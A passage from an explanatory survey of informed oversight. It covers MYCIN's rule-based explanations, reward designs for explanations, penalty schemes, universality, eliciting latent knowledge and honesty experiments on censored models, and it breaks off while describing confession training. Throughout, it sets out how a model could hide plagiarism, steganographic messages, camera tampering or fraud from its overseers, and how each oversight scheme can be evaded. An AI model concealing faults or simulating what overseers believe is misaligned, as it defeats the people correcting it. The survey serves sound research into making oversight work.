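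In a sample session, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program prints that the answer will help determine the organism's category, followed by Rule 37. Under this rule, given the stain, shape and response to oxygen already established, the organism probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae family if the infection did not start in hospital. Typing WHY again moves up the tree to the rule that uses the category, and HOW moves down the tree. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism was Gram-negative, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

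MYCIN's explanations come from the same rules and record as its decisions, so unless the software has a bug, it cannot cite a rule that it did not use.

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the MYCIN project, traces the program's explanation feature to a debugging command that displayed the rule in use. The developers later listed acceptance and persuasion among the reasons to provide explanations, and a survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were the most important requirement for such a program. But a doctor's approval did not automatically change what MYCIN printed, whereas it would have if the program had learned to explain itself from a reward.

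The rules left out a good deal. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes the problems this caused when the project tried to use them to teach medical students. One rule forbids tetracycline for children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program did not contain this reason, so MYCIN could only cite the rule, not justify it. It also could not explain the order of its questions, because it tried rules in numerical order, which was just the order in which people had entered them. The certainty ratings were ambiguous too, because in rules about causes they generally mixed the strength of the evidence with the importance of considering a diagnosis. Asking physicians did not always fill the gaps, because they often couldn't justify the rules they followed.

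These gaps matter more for teaching than for informed oversight. An overseer with the rules and the history tree had all the information that MYCIN used. The overseer might think a rule was wrong, but MYCIN had no evidence about the rule that the overseer lacked.

This design requires people to write the rules, and nobody knows how to write rules that would do what a modern language model does. Some researchers instead train neural networks in ways that make their insides simpler. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several such methods, including weight-sparse training, which sets most of a network's weights to zero so that each part depends on only a few others. This makes the computation easier to trace, but somebody still has to interpret the network because it is not a list of rules in English.

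### A second model as the explainer

If developers can't make a model readable, they can train a second model to write an explanation from the first model's activations and perhaps its output. The second model's reward depends only on Info, not on whether the overseer likes the output, so the reward gives it no incentive to hide a fault.

Christiano pointed out that the second model's job is difficult because training shapes the first model's internal representations to serve its own task, not to make them readable to another model. Suppose the first model writes an essay and its activations contain the information that one paragraph follows a certain book. Its later layers can use this information because they were trained together with the earlier layers that encode it. The second model has to discover the encoding from outside, and the encoding may change as the first model continues to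 train. So even with as much computing power as the first model, the second model could miss information that the first uses easily.

The explainer could also earn a decent score without reading the activations, by looking at the essay and naming the books that such an essay would probably draw on. Mayne and colleagues' comparison with other models' explanations suggests that such guesses can be quite useful. But guessing fails when the source is a book the explainer has never encountered, which is when the overseer most needs help.

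Developers could reward the first model for making its activations easy to read. But that model would earn reward both for producing a good output and for revealing its faults, and these aims can conflict. Several research groups have nevertheless built separate explainers for language models. Barez and colleagues' survey covers methods such as LatentQA, which trains a language model to describe activations in words.

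### One reward for the answer and the explanation

The model that produced an output already has the relevant information, so it is an obvious candidate to explain that output. Taylor and colleagues describe Christiano's suggestion that the system output an action together with a report, which should be as informative as possible even when this lowers the action's score. The simplest way to train the system would be to reward it for B + λ·Info, where B is the action's score, Info is the score for the report's informativeness, and λ is the weight given to Info.

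A small example shows why this fails. A model can write an original essay that draws on 2 sources or a derivative one that copies from 10. It then lists some or all of the sources it used. The overseer can't recognise a source that the model doesn't list, and gives an essay with k listed sources the score B = 0.9 − 0.08k. The explanation earns Info = k/10. The total reward is

0.9 − 0.08k + λk/10 = 0.9 + 0.1k(λ − 0.8).

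Each listed source costs the model 0.08 in B and earns it λ/10. The table gives the total reward for three values of λ:

| Essay and sources listed | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either essay, none listed | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Original, both listed | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Derivative, all 10 listed | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

If λ is below 0.8, listing a source lowers the total, so the model hides all of its sources and both essays earn 0.9. If λ is above 0.8, each listed source raises the total, and the derivative essay wins because it has more sources to list. At exactly 0.8, every choice earns 0.9. No value of λ makes the fully referenced original essay the single best choice.

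Different formulas for B and Info would not fix this as long as both depend only on the number of sources listed. A model can always write the derivative essay and list only two of its ten sources. The overseer then sees two sources, as with the original essay, and has to give the same reward.

A comment on the Arbital entry says the problem with a large λ is that it produces actions "optimized to be info-rich", meaning that the model picks actions because they give it a lot to explain. A similar problem arises when developers reward a model for each correct step of its reasoning as well as for its final answer. *CAPO* (2025) reports that if the rewards for steps dominate, the model writes long series of easy, correct steps and neglects the actual goal.

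In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, the AI safety researcher William Saunders proposed a repair that relies on the overseer's memory. The overseer scores each output before reading its explanation, but uses everything it has learned from earlier explanations. Info rewards only what is new to the overseer. The first time the model submits the derivative essay and reveals its ten sources, both the essay and the explanation score well. The overseer then knows the trick, so both score badly the next time. Training treats each essay as a separate episode, so the model gains nothing by withholding an explanation now to protect its reward later.

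This works only if an explanation helps the overseer check more than one essay. A list of ten books exposes one derivative essay, but the model could copy ten other books next time. A description of how the model disguises copied text would be more useful. Saunders acknowledged that rewarding each kind of explanation only once would make training much harder. The model may also learn a deception well before it learns to explain it, and until then the overseer would reward the deception.

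### Separate credit for the answer and the explanation

In the split-reward design, the same model still writes y and z, but the reward for y is B alone and the reward for z is Info alone. With the numbers above, each listed source adds 0.1 to Info without lowering the explanation's reward, so the best explanation lists every source. The original essay scores B = 0.9 − 0.16 = 0.74, and the derivative one scores B = 0.9 − 0.80 = 0.10. Only B affects the choice of essay, so the model does better by writing the original one. Developers don't have to find the right λ because the two scores are never added together.

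Developers can split the credit during backpropagation, the procedure that works backwards through a network from its output to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that output. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a text, and training changes the weights in the direction that makes the text more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. (Practical methods first subtract an average reward, so that below-average texts become less likely.) If ∇ stands for that direction and x is the input, the combined reward gives the update

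(B + λ·Info) × [∇ log P(y given x) + ∇ log P(z given x and y)],

and the split reward gives

B × ∇ log P(y given x) + Info × ∇ log P(z given x and y).

The second formula removes both harmful incentives in the example. Because Info no longer multiplies the term for y, the model gets no credit for choosing an essay with more to disclose. It also gets no credit for leaving out a source that would lower the essay's score, because B no longer multiplies the term for z.

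Other kinds of training also need to separate credit. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes a database query in which only the selected column is wrong. Ordinary methods apply one overall score to every token (a word or part of a word), so if credit for the rest of the query outweighs the penalty, the wrong column is rewarded too. The paper's method runs the response through the model again, with and without the information that each reward's checker used, to estimate which tokens each reward concerns. An essay with a separate list of sources is an easier case, because developers know where the answer ends and the explanation begins.

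Christiano doubted that splitting the credit would achieve the goal. The formulas control how much credit each piece of text gets, but the same weights produce both pieces. Rewarding more informative explanations or higher-scoring essays may therefore change both. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports experiments in which penalties based only on a reasoning model's outputs also changed its reasoning traces, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

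The model can also still be rewarded for essays it cannot explain well. Suppose it copies from ten sources, but the part of its computation that writes z can identify only one. The derivative essay then scores 0.82, higher than the 0.74 for the fully referenced original. The explanation is already as informative as the model can make it, so the reward for z does not correct this. If such essays turn up during training, the reward for y makes them more common. The design therefore works only if the information used to write the essay is also available for writing the explanation, and neither reward guarantees that.

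The example also assumes that every listed source is real. If Info only counts titles, the model can add eight invented ones to the original essay. Both essays then list ten sources and score 0.10, so the reward no longer favours the original. With the combined reward at λ = 1, the original essay with eight invented sources earns 1.10, the same as the fully referenced derivative one.

A better version of Info would give credit only for sources that the overseer can confirm, and deduct something for each false one. This is practical for plagiarism, which is easy to check once the overseer knows the title. If B also ignores sources that fail the check, the scores return to 0.74 and 0.10. A statement such as "I chose this argument because graders tend to like it" is harder to check, because there is no source to look up. Most of the practical difficulty of the split-reward design is in finding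 a trustworthy Info score. Recent experiments that reward language models for honest self-reports separately from their tasks face the same difficulty.

### What a report would have to contain

A list of sources can reveal plagiarism, but it would not reveal a message hidden in a picture of a cat. The overseer would need to know how the system chose the picture's lowest-order bits. Taylor and colleagues asked what kind of report could reveal both offences and a third that nobody had considered. They did not have an answer, and suggested that researchers study both which forms of report would be sufficient and how to train a system to fill them in.

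MYCIN's designers dealt with a milder version of this by trying to anticipate every type of question a user might ask and writing a separate routine for each. This was feasible because MYCIN had only one way of reasoning, and its designers had written it. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a neural network can go wrong.

A free-text report can describe almost any offence, but the overseer has to score reports on subjects it did not ask about, and it may not realise that a particular disclosure is important. A model could also hide the one sentence that matters among a thousand other true sentences about its essay. A complete record of the activations leaves out nothing about the computation, but nobody can read it.

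A report can also be a network the overseer runs. In *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, Saunders outlined an experiment in which an agent alters data so that the overseer can't use it to work out a sensitive fact, such as a person's age. The agent also gets a reward for secretly preserving that fact in a form that its second network can extract. A copy of this network serves as the report. By running it, the overseer can measure how much the agent has hidden. The agent chooses how much random noise to add to the copy, which gives the researchers a simple measure of its honesty.

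This report requires no English and is easy to check, but it reveals only one offence. The researchers have to know in advance which fact the agent might hide, so the report does not solve the problem of the unlisted third offence.

### Rewarding an agent for variety

Some early proposals change the reward the overseer gives so that an agent gains less from hidden faults, whether or not it explains itself well. Jessica Taylor's *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* starts from the problem that many outputs may get the same top score from the overseer. If some of them are bad in ways the overseer can't see, the agent has no reason to avoid the bad ones.

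Taylor suggested scoring the agent's whole range of behaviour instead of single outputs. Let p(y) be the probability that the agent produces y, and q(y) the probability of y under some reference distribution, such as one in which all strings are equally likely. The agent's objective is then to maximise

average of B(y) − τ × average of log(p(y)/q(y)),

where both averages are over the agent's own outputs and τ is a positive number that developers choose. The second term is a penalty for departing from q. If q treats all outputs alike, this amounts to a reward for entropy, which measures how varied and unpredictable the outputs are. The objective has exactly one solution, in which p(y) is proportional to q(y) × exp(B(y)/τ). Two outputs with the same B and the same q must therefore be equally common.

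Suppose a million outputs tie for the top score and ten of them are secretly bad. An agent that maximises B alone could produce a bad one every time. Under Taylor's objective, only about one in 100,000 of the agent's top-scoring outputs would be bad.

The proposal thus assumes that bad outputs are rare among those that look good. Christiano replied that they might be common. A good plan may have to get every step right, whereas a plan with one subtle bug may leave many choices open in the other steps. If 990,000 of the million top-scoring outputs were bad, the ideal agent under Taylor's objective would produce a bad one 99% of the time.

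Christiano thought measuring the entropy was a more basic difficulty, because the obvious method fails. That method is to train a second model to estimate how likely the agent is to produce each output. The second model can't tell encrypted messages in cat pictures from random bits any more than the overseer can, so it would rate both kinds of picture as equally varied.

Taylor suggested having the agent produce its output one bit at a time and state the probability of each bit before drawing it at random. The overseer could then calculate the entropy from these probabilities. But this makes some outputs very hard to produce, and Taylor agreed that a more flexible version would fail when outputs come from a one-way function. Taylor was also unsure whether any value of τ would be both low enough to reward good work and high enough to make one solution clearly better than the rest. Even then,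 an agent that nearly reached the best score might be using a bad strategy.

### Rare checks with very large penalties

The eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that a punishment should be larger if it is less certain. In another early proposal, *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders applied this principle to cases where the overseer has only a tiny chance of catching an offence.

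Suppose a library contains a million books and the agent copies its essay from one of them. The overseer picks a single book at random and compares it with the essay, so its chance of detecting the copying is p = 1/1,000,000. If it finds a match, it gives the agent a reward of −1/p, which is minus one million. Otherwise the agent gets its usual score, B, which is at most 1. The expected reward for copying is

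(1 − p) × B − p × (1/p) = (1 − p) × B − 1,

which is always below zero. With B = 0.9, it is about −0.1. An original essay matches no book and keeps its full score, so an agent that understands the rule and knows what it copied does better by writing its own essay. The overseer never has to read the whole library.

Saunders stated three assumptions. The overseer must be able to draw at random from a set that always contains something that would expose the offence. It must also know p or a lower bound on p, which is enough because underestimating p only makes the penalty larger. Finally, the agent must correctly predict the effect of the penalty. An agent that learns only from rewards it has received can't do this if the penalty never occurs. In the oracle example, the overseer would have to guess the right one of roughly 10³⁰ strings, so a billion training episodes would almost certainly include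 no detections.

The agent may also be unsure whether it has broken the rule, since its writing might happen to resemble a book it has never read. Saunders gives the example of an agent choosing between an essay on Shakespeare and one on an obscure blog post. An accidental match is much more likely for the Shakespeare essay because so many people have written about him, so the agent would choose the blog post even if the overseer would find the Shakespeare essay more valuable. Uncertainty also gives the agent a reason to prefer actions whose faults, if any, would be hard to detect. Saunders proposes basing the penalty on the probability that an action is forbidden, but this requires estimating how likely the overseer is to detect a forbidden action.

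The overseer could search the agent's memory instead of a library. Saunders suggested checking random locations in a record of the agent's memory, in case one of them shows what the agent did. A commenter on *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* observed that an overseer with a reliable record of which books the agent consulted could read those books. Both ideas need a record that the overseer can interpret.

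Saunders also described a version in which the agent submits a report explaining each action, and the overseer penalises the agent if some other explanation would have made the action look worse. To look for such an explanation, the overseer could draw random strings of text up to some maximum length. Nearly all of them would be gibberish, so p would be extremely small. Saunders added that such a large set of strings might also include some that would persuade the overseer that a safe action was forbidden.

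## Whether an overseer can learn everything the system knows

The designs above aim to give the overseer particular missing facts, such as the source of a copied essay. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* states the more general principle that an overseer can rule out misalignment by knowing everything the system "knew" and always endorsing its outputs correctly. How useful this principle is depends on what counts as knowledge and whether an overseer could ever have all of the system's knowledge.

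### What the principle requires

The paper calls a harmful output misaligned if the system produced it for "intrinsic" reasons that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. Extrinsic reasons lie in the outside world. If an AI system tells a joke about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, the joke causes harm for an extrinsic reason, and the paper classes such cases as mistakes.

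The principle does not cover mistakes. The paper gives the example of a system that designs a new compound, like the fictional "ice-nine" in Kurt Vonnegut's novel, without predicting its destructive properties. The authors think severe harm from mistakes is less likely than severe harm from misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering deals with mistakes fairly well. The exclusion still matters because they name the development of new technologies as one of the two settings where a severe mistake is most plausible.

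Knowledge in this sense also includes things the system cannot put into words. A factor counts if researchers could train a probe (a small model that reads information from another model's activations) to predict it. Habits the system learned in training also count. They are like unconscious biases, which affect people who could not describe them.

Even a sincere explanation from the system may not give the overseer everything the principle requires. In one of the paper's scenarios, developers reward a stock-trading system for making money and penalise it when they catch it trading on inside information. Training may then favour a system that "honestly believes" its trades were legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraud. If an overseer asked about the trades, the system would sincerely deny any wrongdoing. The evidence would be in the training record, which shows that undetected fraud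 earned rewards.

The requirement that overseers always endorse outputs correctly is also demanding, because an overseer with all the facts may still misunderstand them or give them the wrong weight. The paper's target is the judgement a person would reach after understanding all the system's reasons and reflecting for as long as necessary. Developers could try to approximate that judgement by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's outputs to a human judge. According to the paper, people may also be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, in which case developers could try to model the bias and correct for it.

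### Defining "better informed"

To check whether an overseer knows everything a system knows, developers need a way to compare what the two know. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano defines a question-answering system as "ascription universal" if it is better informed than any simpler computation.

It is easy to find out what a question-answerer believes by asking it. Other computations may answer dishonestly or not at all, so an observer has to ascribe beliefs to them another way. The observer could assume that a chess program is trying to win, and infer from its moves that it expects black to win a certain line of play. Or the observer could examine how a program's output depends on the facts. If a program prints 1 for a certain number, and would have printed 0 if that number were not prime, it "knows" that the number is prime.

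Different methods ascribe different beliefs to the same computation. Christiano requires the question-answerer to know more than any reasonable method would credit the computation with knowing, rather than choosing one method. A method is reasonable if it does not itself do the hard work of finding the answers. For example, a program that answers yes to every question will say yes when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be unreasonable to credit the program with knowing the theorem.

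Being better informed cannot mean being more accurate on every question, because learning a true fact can make some estimates worse. A doctor who learns that a patient has a fever will raise the estimated chance of flu, which moves it further from the truth if the patient has malaria. Christiano's definition therefore relies on which beliefs an observer would trust. Let E stand for the observer's expectations, E₁ for the question-answerer's and E₂ for those that some method ascribes to the computation. E₁ dominates E₂ if, for any quantity X (within fixed bounds) and any suitable information Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

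E[X given Φ] = E[E₁[X] given Φ].

This means the observer's best estimate of X is the estimate it expects the question-answerer to have, whatever else it learns about the two sets of beliefs. Suppose the question-answerer puts the chance of a network attack at 80%, and the beliefs ascribed to the computation put it at 20%. An observer who knows both figures adopts 80% rather than a number in between.

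No fixed question-answerer could dominate every computation, because some larger computation will always have more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore lets the question-answerer's resources grow with the complexity of the computation. In a more practical version, the question-answerer can also examine the computation, for instance by sharing a neural network's weights and activations throughout training.

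Knowing everything the system knows is a lower standard than understanding everything about how its network works. Christiano said in a discussion that the overseer only needs the facts the model knows. His example was linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data. He thought linear regression probably knows nothing its users don't, even though it finds the formula much more easily than they could by hand.

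### Why a universal overseer would be enough

Christiano used the definition to argue that a universal overseer would solve informed oversight. If U(a) is the true value of an action a, the argument goes as follows:

1. The overseer rewards each action with its own estimate of U(a).
2. Training succeeds, so the agent chooses the action with the highest reward. If it chooses a₁ over a₂, the overseer's estimate of U(a₁) must be at least as high as its estimate of U(a₂).
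3. The overseer is universal from the developers' point of view. Whatever they learn about the agent's beliefs, their best estimates of U(a₁) and U(a₂) are the overseer's.
4. The developers therefore also expect a₁ to be at least as good as a₂.

Without the third step, the agent's choice of a₁ might be a bad sign, because the agent could have chosen it because of a flaw that the overseer had missed. Universality removes this worry, since if the agent knows that an essay is a copy, the overseer knows it too and has already lowered its estimate. Christiano gives a similar example, in which a computation proposes a computer design with a hidden back door for attackers. If the back door will work, a universal overseer will know about it.

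The second step assumes that the agent keeps choosing the highest-reward action in situations unlike those it trained on, and getting it to do so is a separate problem. The conclusion is also only about what developers should expect, and Christiano acknowledged that things could still go wrong. He thought the argument was good enough because it would remove a specific reason to expect a disaster.

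### Difficulties with the definition

The definition has no precise test for which ascriptions of beliefs are "reasonable", and Christiano called this its biggest source of informality. One commenter argued that nobody can infer an imperfectly rational agent's beliefs from its outputs without first assuming how it is irrational. Requiring the overseer to beat every reasonable ascription partly avoids this problem, since nobody has to find the correct one, and Christiano expected the crazier ones to be easier to beat.

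The definition also depends on the observer. The equation can hold for every X only if the question-answerer knows everything the observer knows, and another commenter pointed out that this would include a random number the observer had just thought of. An overseer might also be universal from the point of view of a company's engineers but not of its users. Christiano hoped that a better definition would refer to justified belief instead of a particular observer, but noted that philosophers had long worked on similar questions without making enough progress for this purpose.

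Another objection is that a system can be harmful even if it does very little reasoning when it runs. If someone replaced a deceptive system with a table listing all of its outputs in advance, an observer might find no hidden beliefs to ascribe to the table, because it does not reason, but its outputs would be just as harmful. The answer is to compare the overseer with the whole process that produced the system, including its training, but this makes the overseer's task much larger.

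Even a perfect definition would not show that such an overseer can exist. Christiano thought none of his practical candidates was plausibly universal without some additional mechanism. He was particularly concerned about systems whose reasoning works but is alien to people. Even a familiar kind of reasoning can be hard to translate. For example, a system might simulate a room with two people in it, atom by atom. The simulation would contain a great deal of information about them, but an overseer could extract it only by finding the rules that connect atoms to people.

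### Approving only what the overseer understands

In a discussion with Christiano, a commenter asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale it could not follow. An overseer who did this would not need to know everything the agent knows. The agent would perform no better than the overseer, but developers could strengthen both later.

Christiano repeated his objection that this gives up actions that work for obscure reasons. He added that a stronger overseer might not solve the problem, because by the time it can see why one such action works, the agent may have found others that are even harder to explain, and the overseer may never catch up. In an interview, he imagined an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that people can't understand. If people reject such designs, they permanently give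 up a large class of things the system could do. They could instead accept the design and see whether it works, but the system may know that a result only looks good.

He also questioned what it would mean to accept only actions that the overseer understands. Any real action has many consequences, and the overseer will understand only some of them. A sequence of bits crossing a network may look harmless and still cause a lot of trouble. The rule depends on separating actions the overseer fully understands from those they don't, but there may be no actions that the overseer fully understands.

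The commenter then proposed that the overseer ask how much it would approve of an action if it had thought of the action itself. The overseer would sometimes approve plans with bad consequences it had not foreseen, but it would also make such mistakes when acting alone. Christiano thought there was still a difference, because an overseer that works out a sophisticated plan normally understands why the plan should work. The exception was plans that the overseer finds by a very powerful search, which he considered dangerous for the same reason as the agent's plans. He also granted that much ordinary reasoning takes the form "things like this have worked before", and that an overseer relying on such reasoning faces some of the same risks.

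The exchange does not rule out a partial version of the rule. Developers could reject poorly understood actions when a failure would be catastrophic, and accept the loss of some useful ones. The overseer could still approve harmful actions that it wrongly thinks it understands.

### The diamond in the vault

To judge actions it does not understand, an overseer needs to get the relevant knowledge from the system. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group, described this as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Its report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner cannot follow what the system does.

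One part of the system, the predictor, uses camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage people would rate highly. Some of these actions protect the diamond, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera and produce footage that looks just as good.

If the predictor correctly predicts footage from a camera that someone has tampered with, it must have information about the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues consider only clear cases of knowledge, in which a question concerns something concrete, the model understands the words, and the accuracy of its predictions depends on the fact in question. They do not define knowledge in general.

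A natural solution is to train a reporter, an additional part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The difficulty lies in how developers would train it:

1. Developers can reward the reporter reliably only on questions they can answer themselves, so they choose cases where people can see what happened.
2. In those cases, what happened is also what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions.
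3. A reporter can learn to translate the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. Christiano and colleagues call this the direct translator.
4. A reporter can instead learn to work out what a person would conclude. They call this the human simulator.
5. The two reporters give the same answers throughout training and earn the same reward, so the reward gives no reason to prefer the direct translator.

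Their answers differ only when a person would be wrong:

| What happened | What a person would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed in place | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A robber visibly took it | It is gone | No | No |
| A robber took it after tampering with the camera | It is there | No | Yes |
| It stayed, but glare hid it from the camera | It is gone | Yes | No |

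Developers want the reporter mainly for cases like the hidden theft, where the human simulator only repeats what they already believe. If a case like the glare is mislabelled in the training data, the reward favours the human simulator because it reproduces the error.

The argument leaves open whether training would produce a human simulator or a direct translator. That would depend on other features of training, such as a tendency to find simpler solutions. Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible that direct translation would be the most natural solution. But they reject any method that could plausibly fail, because a method that works on today's systems might stop working soon after systems become more capable than people.

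### Ways to favour the honest reporter

Developers could look for training cases in which the two reporters give different answers. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person might think of exploiting any of a hundred software flaws. The operator uses number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong and loses reward.

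But a better simulator would imitate an observer who checks all hundred flaws, and it would answer correctly throughout training. It would fail only when the system used an attack that no person could have thought of, such as one that relies on an unknown property of transistors.

AI assistants could teach people about transistors and anything else they need to know, but finding an explanation that people can follow may take much more compute than training a network to make a prediction. A future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less compute to train than a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. With limited compute, people would then be unable to learn everything the predictor had learned.

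A more radical proposal is for people to adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, even if they would never have found it through ordinary science. That model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and then people could not use it to label the cases they care about. ARC describes the core difficulty as finding how an AI system's model of the world corresponds to a human one.

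Developers could instead train on ordinary cases and penalise a feature that human simulators are more likely to have. The table lists the main proposals from the 2021 report and a later proposal, from ARC's *ELK prize results*, to reward variety in the answers.

| What developers penalise | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor is large enough, translating its concepts is more complex than imitating a person |
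| Computing time | The translator can look up results that the predictor has already worked out | Human reasoning about the training cases may be quick to imitate, while searching a huge predictor is slow |
| Relying on results the predictor reaches late | The translator can answer once the predictor has worked out the theft, before it works out the footage | If a robber tampers with the camera first, what people will believe is settled before the theft |
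| Working with many different predictors | The translator depends on the details of one predictor | A simulator can memorise what its own predictor looks like and answer nonsense for any other |
| Inconsistent answers across similar cases | The simulator reports tampering only where people could see it | A dishonest reporter can learn to pass whatever consistency checks people apply |
| Answers that vary too little | The simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same | A dishonest reporter can vary its answers at random |

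Christiano and colleagues found the counterexample about computing time less convincing than the earlier ones, because a clever set of training cases might make imitation need so much computing time that training would favor direct translation. They also thought their argument against consistency checks was far from conclusive. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at about 50%.

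### What feedback alone cannot guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the central argument into a theorem. They represent the world as a causal diagram, in which arrows show which variables affect which others. A variable is latent if the developers cannot observe it, and the reward they give the system cannot depend on it directly. For example, a system might answer questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects those readings, but nobody measures it, so developers cannot check an answer about sunshine against the true value.

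According to the theorem, a training method that uses only feedback on the agent's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. It may instead produce an agent that simulates how developers evaluate its answers. The theorem applies both to systems that only answer questions and to those that act in the world.

Another of their examples shows how the source of the feedback matters. The wind gauge at a weather station jams and always shows "no wind", and the system learns of the fault. If developers check its answers against a second station, the system does best by ignoring the broken gauge and estimating the wind from its other information. If they check its answers against the same broken gauge, it does best by answering "no wind", even when it knows the wind is blowing.

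The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but a training method might still produce honest systems nearly every time. The theorem also does not cover methods that use more than behaviour, such as those that examine activations or penalise features of the reporter's computation. It does mean that a perfect record on questions developers can check does not prove that a system will be honest about the rest.

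### From questions people can check to questions they can't

How well honest answers generalise in practice is therefore an empirical question. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a mathematical condition for when generalisation should work, in a simplified setting where each outcome is a list of numbers representing its features. People's judgements of the outcomes they understand determine how to judge the rest if and only if each of the rest is a weighted combination of the outcomes they understand.

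The vault shows how this condition can fail. Let d be 1 if the diamond is there, t be 1 if someone has tampered with the camera, and s be 1 if the tampering shows. Suppose the value of an outcome is a weighted sum of d, t and s. People give 10 to an ordinary safe diamond (1, 0, 0) and 2 to a case of visible tampering (1, 1, 1). The weight on d must then be 10, and the weights on t and s must add up to −8, but these judgements do not show how to divide the −8 between them:

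| Weight on tampering, t | Weight on visible tampering, s | Value of hidden tampering (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0 | 2 |
| −4 | −4 | 6 |
| 0 | −8 | 10 |

All three rows are consistent with everything people said. In the top row, hidden tampering is as bad as visible tampering. In the bottom row, it is no problem at all, as with the human simulator. A single understood case of hidden tampering, such as one the developers had staged themselves, would settle which row is right. This makes the approach look more hopeful than ARC's worst cases do, but it assumes that hidden tampering by a system involves the same features as staged tampering. With a real network, nobody has a complete list of the features to check.

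Some experiments, several of them cited in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), suggest that models have knowledge their answers don't express. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that larger models do this better. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell used a model's internal state to predict whether a statement it had written was true, even when the text was misleading. Burns and colleagues found patterns in activations that track truth, without using labelled answers to find them.

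These results are encouraging, but they do not show whether the probes detect what is true or what people believe. Researchers can only test a probe on questions whose answers they know, and both kinds of probe would get the same score on those questions.

One way around this is to study models that hide facts which the researchers know. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested ways of getting honest answers from two censored models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. GPT-4.1 Mini served as an uncensored reference:

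| Method | Honesty score, Qwen3-32B | Responses containing lies, Qwen3-32B | Honesty score, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question, no reasoning trace | 42.8% | 36.6% | 17.2% |
| Ordinary question, with reasoning trace | 42.1% | 36.6% | 14.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it | 53.4% | 29.0% | 23.1% |
| Having the model continue a text | 62.9% | 16.9% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, for comparison | 94.0% | 3.9% | 94.0% |

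Letting Qwen3-32B write a reasoning trace before answering made almost no difference. Having it continue a text raised its honesty score by 20 points and more than halved the share of responses containing lies. It also raised the share of relevant facts mentioned from 44.9% to 53.5%. The model therefore contained at least some of the information that it left out when asked ordinary questions.

The best score in the table is far below the reference model's, and the scores do not show how much of the gap comes from the model hiding facts and how much from it not knowing them. The researchers could tell which method worked best because they knew the facts. An overseer who did not know them would have two conflicting answers from the same model and would need some other reason to trust one of them. Censorship may also be easier to overcome than a human simulator, since a censored model may have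 learned the facts in words before it learned to avoid them.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training for the harder case directly. Developers train a model on a range of oversight standards, from poor to good, and tell it which one applies. This gives the model more to generalise from than a single fallible grader would. When they use the model, they ask for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator, hoping it will use its own knowledge to extend the pattern beyond the best evaluator it saw in training. However, a human simulator could also learn to imitate graders of different quality, and might treat the "ideal" one as a very careful person who still can't detect the tampering.

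A test of generalisation also has to include questions that training has selected because people get them wrong. A reporter could do well on questions that are merely difficult for people and still fail on these. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) examines this problem for AI systems that carry out alignment research, where reviewers have to judge arguments and there is often no clear test of success. Training against reviewers removes the mistakes they notice, so those that remain are concentrated among the ones they are least likely to catch. The systems may also make mistakes unlike human ones, or use arguments that people cannot evaluate. Models that share weights and training data may repeat one another's errors, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence.

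## Rewarding honest self-reports apart from the task

A model that has taken a shortcut often has better evidence of it than any reviewer could find. In December 2025, Manas Joglekar, Boaz Barak and other OpenAI researchers published confession training, a method that rewards the model for disclosing that evidence. Like the split-reward design of 2016, it gives the model one reward for its answer and a separate one for a self-report, called a confession.

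### How confession training works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The model receives a task and answers it, usually after writing a reasoning trace.
2. The normal tests and judges score the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on.
3. A system message, which is an instruction from the developer rather than the user, asks for a report on the answer.
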